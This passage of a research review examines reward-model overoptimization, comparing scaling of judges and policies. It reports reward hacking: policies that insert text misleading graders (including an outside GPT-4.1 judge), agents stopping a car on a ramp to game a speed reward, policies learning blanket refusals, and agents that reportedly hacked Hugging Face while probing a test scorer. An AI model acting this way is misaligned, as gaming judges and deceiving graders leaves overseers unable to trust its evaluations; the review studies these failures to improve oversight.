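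The amount of robustness gained matters too. Mądry and colleagues' image classifier lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy but went from resisting almost no attacks to classifying nearly half of all attacked images correctly. Tamber and colleagues' combined judge lost 0.4 points but still failed against 97% of attacks that substituted plausible words. Nobody knows how much accuracy that judge would lose if it were trained to resist most of them.

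## Whether stronger policies keep pace with stronger judges

Developers replace their policies as well as their judges, and a more capable policy may find errors in a judge that a weaker policy would miss. A better judge could then fail sooner than its predecessor, because the policy training against it is also better.

### Larger policies against the same judge

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy overoptimized at about the same point as a smaller one, though they had expected it to do so sooner. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter judge. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter judge.

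One explanation they offer is that training against a judge mostly reweights answers the policy can already give. A larger policy would then start from a better imitation of human answers but wouldn't search more. That must be roughly true of best-of-n, where the number of draws sets the amount of search. It is less certain for long reinforcement learning runs, where a policy can learn to often give kinds of answers it almost never gave at the start.

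Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might fail once policies could manipulate a judge deliberately. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

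Even much simpler systems can change their behaviour abruptly as they grow. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward formulas for an Atari game and simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood-sugar control. They trained agents on these formulas, varying the agents' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000. More capable agents did worse on the true objective with five of the formulas, and with four of those five, the drop came suddenly at a particular size.

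In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute, but the formula rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway did not have to slow down, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car never arrived. Tests on the smaller agents alone would have given little warning that larger agents would behave this way.

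Pan and colleagues used fixed formulas, which are cruder than a trained judge. Four of the nine formulas caused no such harm. In the Atari game, for example, the formula rewarded survival and penalized shooting. Larger agents flew better, so they usually earned more reward and scored more points in the game.

Larger policies can also exploit a reward less. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images, some of which they should refuse for safety reasons. One reward looked only at the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model then classified the trained policies' answers, and the share it counted as reward hacking fell with policy size:

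| Policy size | Answers counted as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

Most of the improvement had appeared by the time the policy reached 8 billion parameters. Even at 32 billion, the larger model rated the trained policy's answer below the original policy's in 54.9% of comparisons. A reward that also checked for keywords from a correct answer lowered that figure to 26.4% and the hacking rate to 11.9%. Improving the reward at 32 billion parameters helped more than quadrupling the policy's size from 8 billion had. These rewards were again rules rather than trained judges, and the model that classified the answers belongs to the same family as the policies.

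The three studies need not conflict. A larger policy is better both at the intended task and at exploiting the judge's errors, and which effect is larger probably depends on how hard the error is to exploit. Refusing a request takes no skill, so a small policy can learn it as easily as a large one. Learning that a stopped car raises everyone else's speed seems to take more capacity. If this is right, larger policies pose the most risk when developers have already fixed the judge's obvious errors.

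### A policy that also fools the gold standard

A modest policy can learn to fool both its own judge and the much larger model that serves as the gold standard. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a language model with about 120 billion parameters, as their gold model. It reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models to reproduce about 164,000 of these scores.

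Some judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and gave a score immediately. Others had up to 8 billion and wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold model scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

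Every policy trained against an immediate-answer judge ended up severely overoptimized. Most reached the maximum proxy reward of 9 while their gold reward collapsed. Larger judges generally delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold reward, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did adding a divergence penalty.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold reward kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The table compares six of the judges. A score of 100 means perfect agreement with the gold model on ordinary answers, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

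| Judge | Agreement with the gold model | Gold reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate | 87.8 | Collapses |
| 14B, immediate, with grading criteria written by the gold model | 89.7 | Collapses |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitation of the gold model | 85.1 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation of the gold model | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

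A judge's agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced high gold rewards despite having nearly the lowest agreement. Reasoning length also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote 43 tokens on average led to worse overoptimization than one that wrote 200, and the most successful version wrote 982.

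Liu and colleagues read about a hundred high-scoring answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found that it no longer did what users asked. Throughout the sample, the answers used the same strategy of including text that misled a grader into accepting them. The gold model's instructions already had rules against such answers, but these failed, as did several rewrites of the instructions aimed at this strategy.

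The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. In the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed competitor. The policy scored 89.6% there, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a second policy, whose judge compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The policies that started from the two other base models scored lower on the benchmark.

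Gold reward is therefore reliable only while the policy can't fool the gold model, just as robust accuracy becomes hard to interpret when attacked images also fool people. The reasoning judges would have looked like a complete success on a plot of gold reward against training steps.

The policy didn't need to match the gold model in size or general ability to fool it, and the gold model wasn't used in the policy's training. But the policy had at least 1.2 million answers graded over 1,200 steps, while the judge stayed fixed. The reasoning judges may also have passed on the gold model's weaknesses, since they had learned from its reasoning. Reasoning judges that never saw that reasoning failed in the usual way, with high proxy reward but low gold reward. Inherited weaknesses can't be the whole explanation, though, because the answers also fooled GPT-4.1.

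The results seem to contradict Raychev and colleagues, whose reasoning judges usually trained worse policies than their immediate-answer judges. But their gold model answered immediately, while Liu and colleagues' reasoned first. In both experiments, the judges that graded the same way as the gold model did better. Part of their apparent advantage may therefore come from sharing the gold model's errors, which would not make a judge more robust by human standards.

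### Spending more on both attack and defence

A fairer comparison lets the defender increase its computation too. Suppose an attacker uses ten times as much computation to find inputs that fool a model. If the defender has to use more than ten times as much on adversarial training to bring the attacker's success rate back down, attack scales better than defence. As a hypothetical example, if each tenfold increase by the attacker required a twentyfold increase by the defender, a thousandfold increase by the attacker would require an 8,000-fold increase by the defender.

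Howe and colleagues compared attack and defence in language models that classify text. More attack computation steadily raised the attack success rate, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained. Attack outpaced adversarial training for all the models they studied, but they found signs that defence might gain the advantage in the long run as adversarially trained models get larger.

These two findings are compatible if matching the attacker takes fewer resources as models grow. In the invented example, the factor of twenty might shrink to fifteen for a larger model and eventually drop below ten. Unlike the attacker's current lead, which was measured, the long-run result is a projection.

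The comparison only partly applies to judges. A text classifier's attacker is an outsider with a separate budget, but the same developer usually pays for both the judge and the policy. That developer can limit the attack by ending the policy's training early, though this gives up any further improvement the policy would have made. Once a policy has found an answer that fools the judge on many prompts, it can reuse that answer without searching again, as Liu and colleagues' policy did.

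### What repeated retraining should gain

Developers can also train a new judge on the policy's latest answers, continue training the policy, and repeat. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their law for reinforcement learning, $R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, where d is the square root of the divergence. Divide the distance d into k rounds of length d/k, with a new judge for each. Assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes

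$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Since log(d/k) equals log d − log k, adding up k such rounds gives

$$R_k(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The gain over a single round is therefore βd log k. Retraining helps because the policy never gets far from the answers its current judge was trained on. It doesn't change α, so it doesn't help with ordinary noise in the judge's scores.

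The formula also implies something stronger. A single round peaks at a distance of d*, with a gold reward of βd*. If every round runs to its own peak, k rounds give k times that reward at k times the distance, or k² times the divergence. The following table uses α = 1 and β = 0.5:

| Rounds | Gold reward at 7.4 nats | Highest gold reward | Divergence at the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 7.4 nats |
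| 2 | 2.30 | 2.72 | 30 nats |
| 4 | 3.24 | 5.44 | 118 nats |

These gains can't continue indefinitely. At a fixed distance, the formula predicts unlimited gold reward as k grows, because in the formula gold reward rises extremely steeply with the first small step away from the judge's training data. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and their law should break down below some minimum distance.

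### What repeated retraining has gained in practice

In the closest experiment, a four-round study by Wolf and colleagues, the benefit levelled off after the third round. This is roughly in line with the formula, which predicts diminishing gains at a fixed distance. Of the total gain from going from one round to four, half should come from the second round, 29% from the third and 21% from the fourth.

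However, the formula doesn't describe the procedure that worked best, in which every round began from the original policy, so distances didn't accumulate across rounds. The improvement must come from a better judge, which in Gao and colleagues' terms means a change in α or β, both of which the formula holds constant.

The variant closest to the assumptions, in which each round continued from the previous policy, did worst. Its average gold reward did not exceed its starting level in the third and fourth rounds. A variant that sampled comparisons the same way but started afresh each round improved gold reward in every round.

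One likely reason is that every round lasted 6,000 steps, whether or not gold reward had already peaked. Under the formula, a round that goes far enough past its peak contributes a negative amount, and further rounds of the same length add to the loss. Wolf and colleagues also point out that prolonged training made the policy's answers less varied, which would leave a new judge with less to choose from. The experiment is therefore evidence against automatically continuing from the last policy, but it doesn't test stopping each round at its peak.

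Wolf and colleagues tried a compromise that gave intermediate results: they averaged the policy's parameters from before and after a round and started the next round from that average. Gold reward rose steadily on average but didn't catch up with the fresh starts, and runs that had overoptimized badly still failed to recover. A judge with 160 million parameters gave better results than one with 70 million, especially with this averaging or when judges from several rounds scored answers together. The policy stayed the same size throughout.

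Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores during training, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. Even with retrained judges, the two distributions moved apart at high divergence in every round, and they did so fastest in the first round.

Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges on a stable judge, one that would come out the same if developers retrained it on the answers of a policy optimized against it. One condition is that a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's answers. This condition generally fails in reinforcement learning, because a slight change in reward can make a completely different answer the best one. So a policy may never run out of new errors to exploit.

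### Judges facing newer models

Judges also lose accuracy on answers from stronger models that never trained against them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) split nine language models into a weaker group, released between June and October 2024, and a stronger group, released between September 2024 and March 2025. The weaker models solved 17 to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems at the first attempt, and the stronger ones solved 42 to 50%.

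Judges were then trained to pick the correct one of two answers from the same model. Three models served as starting points, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, and each was trained in three ways. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders.

Judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers in all nine cases. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points and averaged 3.6. It averaged 3.4 points for the 24-billion-parameter judge, compared with 4.3 and 3.0 for the smaller ones, so tripling the size did not clearly reduce the drop.

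New judges trained on the stronger models' answers were more accurate on those answers than the old judges in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by 4.1 on average. In eight of the nine, the new judges were also more accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models'. The earlier loss therefore seems to come from the old judges having been trained on a different kind of answer, rather than from stronger models' mistakes being harder to detect in general.

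Developers may not have to train a new judge from scratch for each new generation of models. Using one of the training methods, Singh and colleagues continued training the old judges on the newer answers. This recovered all the benefit of a new judge for one 8-billion-parameter model, about half for the other, and more than four fifths for the 24-billion-parameter model.

Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, even when familiar models wrote the answers. The largest judge lost the most accuracy, up to 10.2 points. Retraining on a new policy's answers to old questions may therefore not recover all the lost accuracy.

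These figures probably underestimate how much accuracy a judge loses during training, because none of the nine models had optimized its answers against the judge. They measure only how quickly a judge goes out of date. But the correct answers are known, so the figures don't depend on a gold model that could be fooled.

### When the judge gains ground, holds level or falls behind

The reinforcement learning law gives a simple way to compare the two sides. Let r be the distance the policy travels divided by the distance at which gold reward peaks. At the peak, α equals β(1 + log d*), and substituting this into the law gives

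$$R=R^*\,r\,(1-\log r)$$

where R* is the peak gold reward. The share of the peak that the policy ends up with depends only on r.

| Divergence reached, relative to the peak | r | Share of peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.5 | 85% |
| Equal | 1 | 100% |
| Twice | 1.41 | 92% |
| Four times | 2 | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 2.72 | 0% |

The judge gains on the policy if r falls from one generation of models to the next, keeps pace if r stays the same, and falls behind if r rises. Overshooting the peak divergence slightly causes little loss, but losses grow quickly past twice that divergence.

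For judges to outpace policies, their peaks must move out faster than policies extend their training. The most favourable rate for judges comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that β falls steadily with the logarithm of judge size. Each equal reduction in β moves the peak further than the last. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats, and lowering it to 0.3 moves it to 106. If policies trained for a fixed number of steps and exploited judges no better as they grew, sufficiently large judges would prevent overoptimization. Developers choose whether the first assumption holds. The two policy sizes in Gao and colleagues' experiment and the falling rates in Yao and colleagues' results support the second, but the abrupt changes in Pan and colleagues' results contradict it.

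Judges need continual work to keep pace with policies. Without a divergence penalty, the distance a policy travels grows roughly in proportion to its training steps, so doubling the steps doubles r unless the judge improves. To offset that in the example, β would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.37. Developers can also retrain the judge on current answers or gather more comparisons. The number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to the number of samples in a best-of-n search. In Singh and colleagues' averages, a gain of 4.1 points from new judges roughly offset a loss of 3.6, but nobody was optimizing against the judge. Wolf and colleagues' later rounds look similar under optimization, but their policy didn't grow.

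A judge falls behind most easily when developers leave it unchanged while the policy improves or trains for longer, but a better judge can fall behind too. If a new judge has a β of 0.45 instead of 0.5, peak gold reward rises from 1.36 to 1.53. But if the policy used to stop at its peak of 7.4 nats and now continues past about 26, which takes less than twice as many training steps, its gold reward will be lower than it was with the old judge. In Howe and colleagues' comparison, the attacker likewise gained more from extra computation than the defender did when models already had adversarial training.

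All of these rates rest on the assumptions that change is gradual and that the policy can't fool the gold standard. The first assumption failed for the agents in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, and the second failed for Liu and colleagues' policy. That policy's gold reward rose only slowly for at least the first 700 steps, so a curve fitted at step 600 would not have predicted the later surge or the deceptive answers that caused it.
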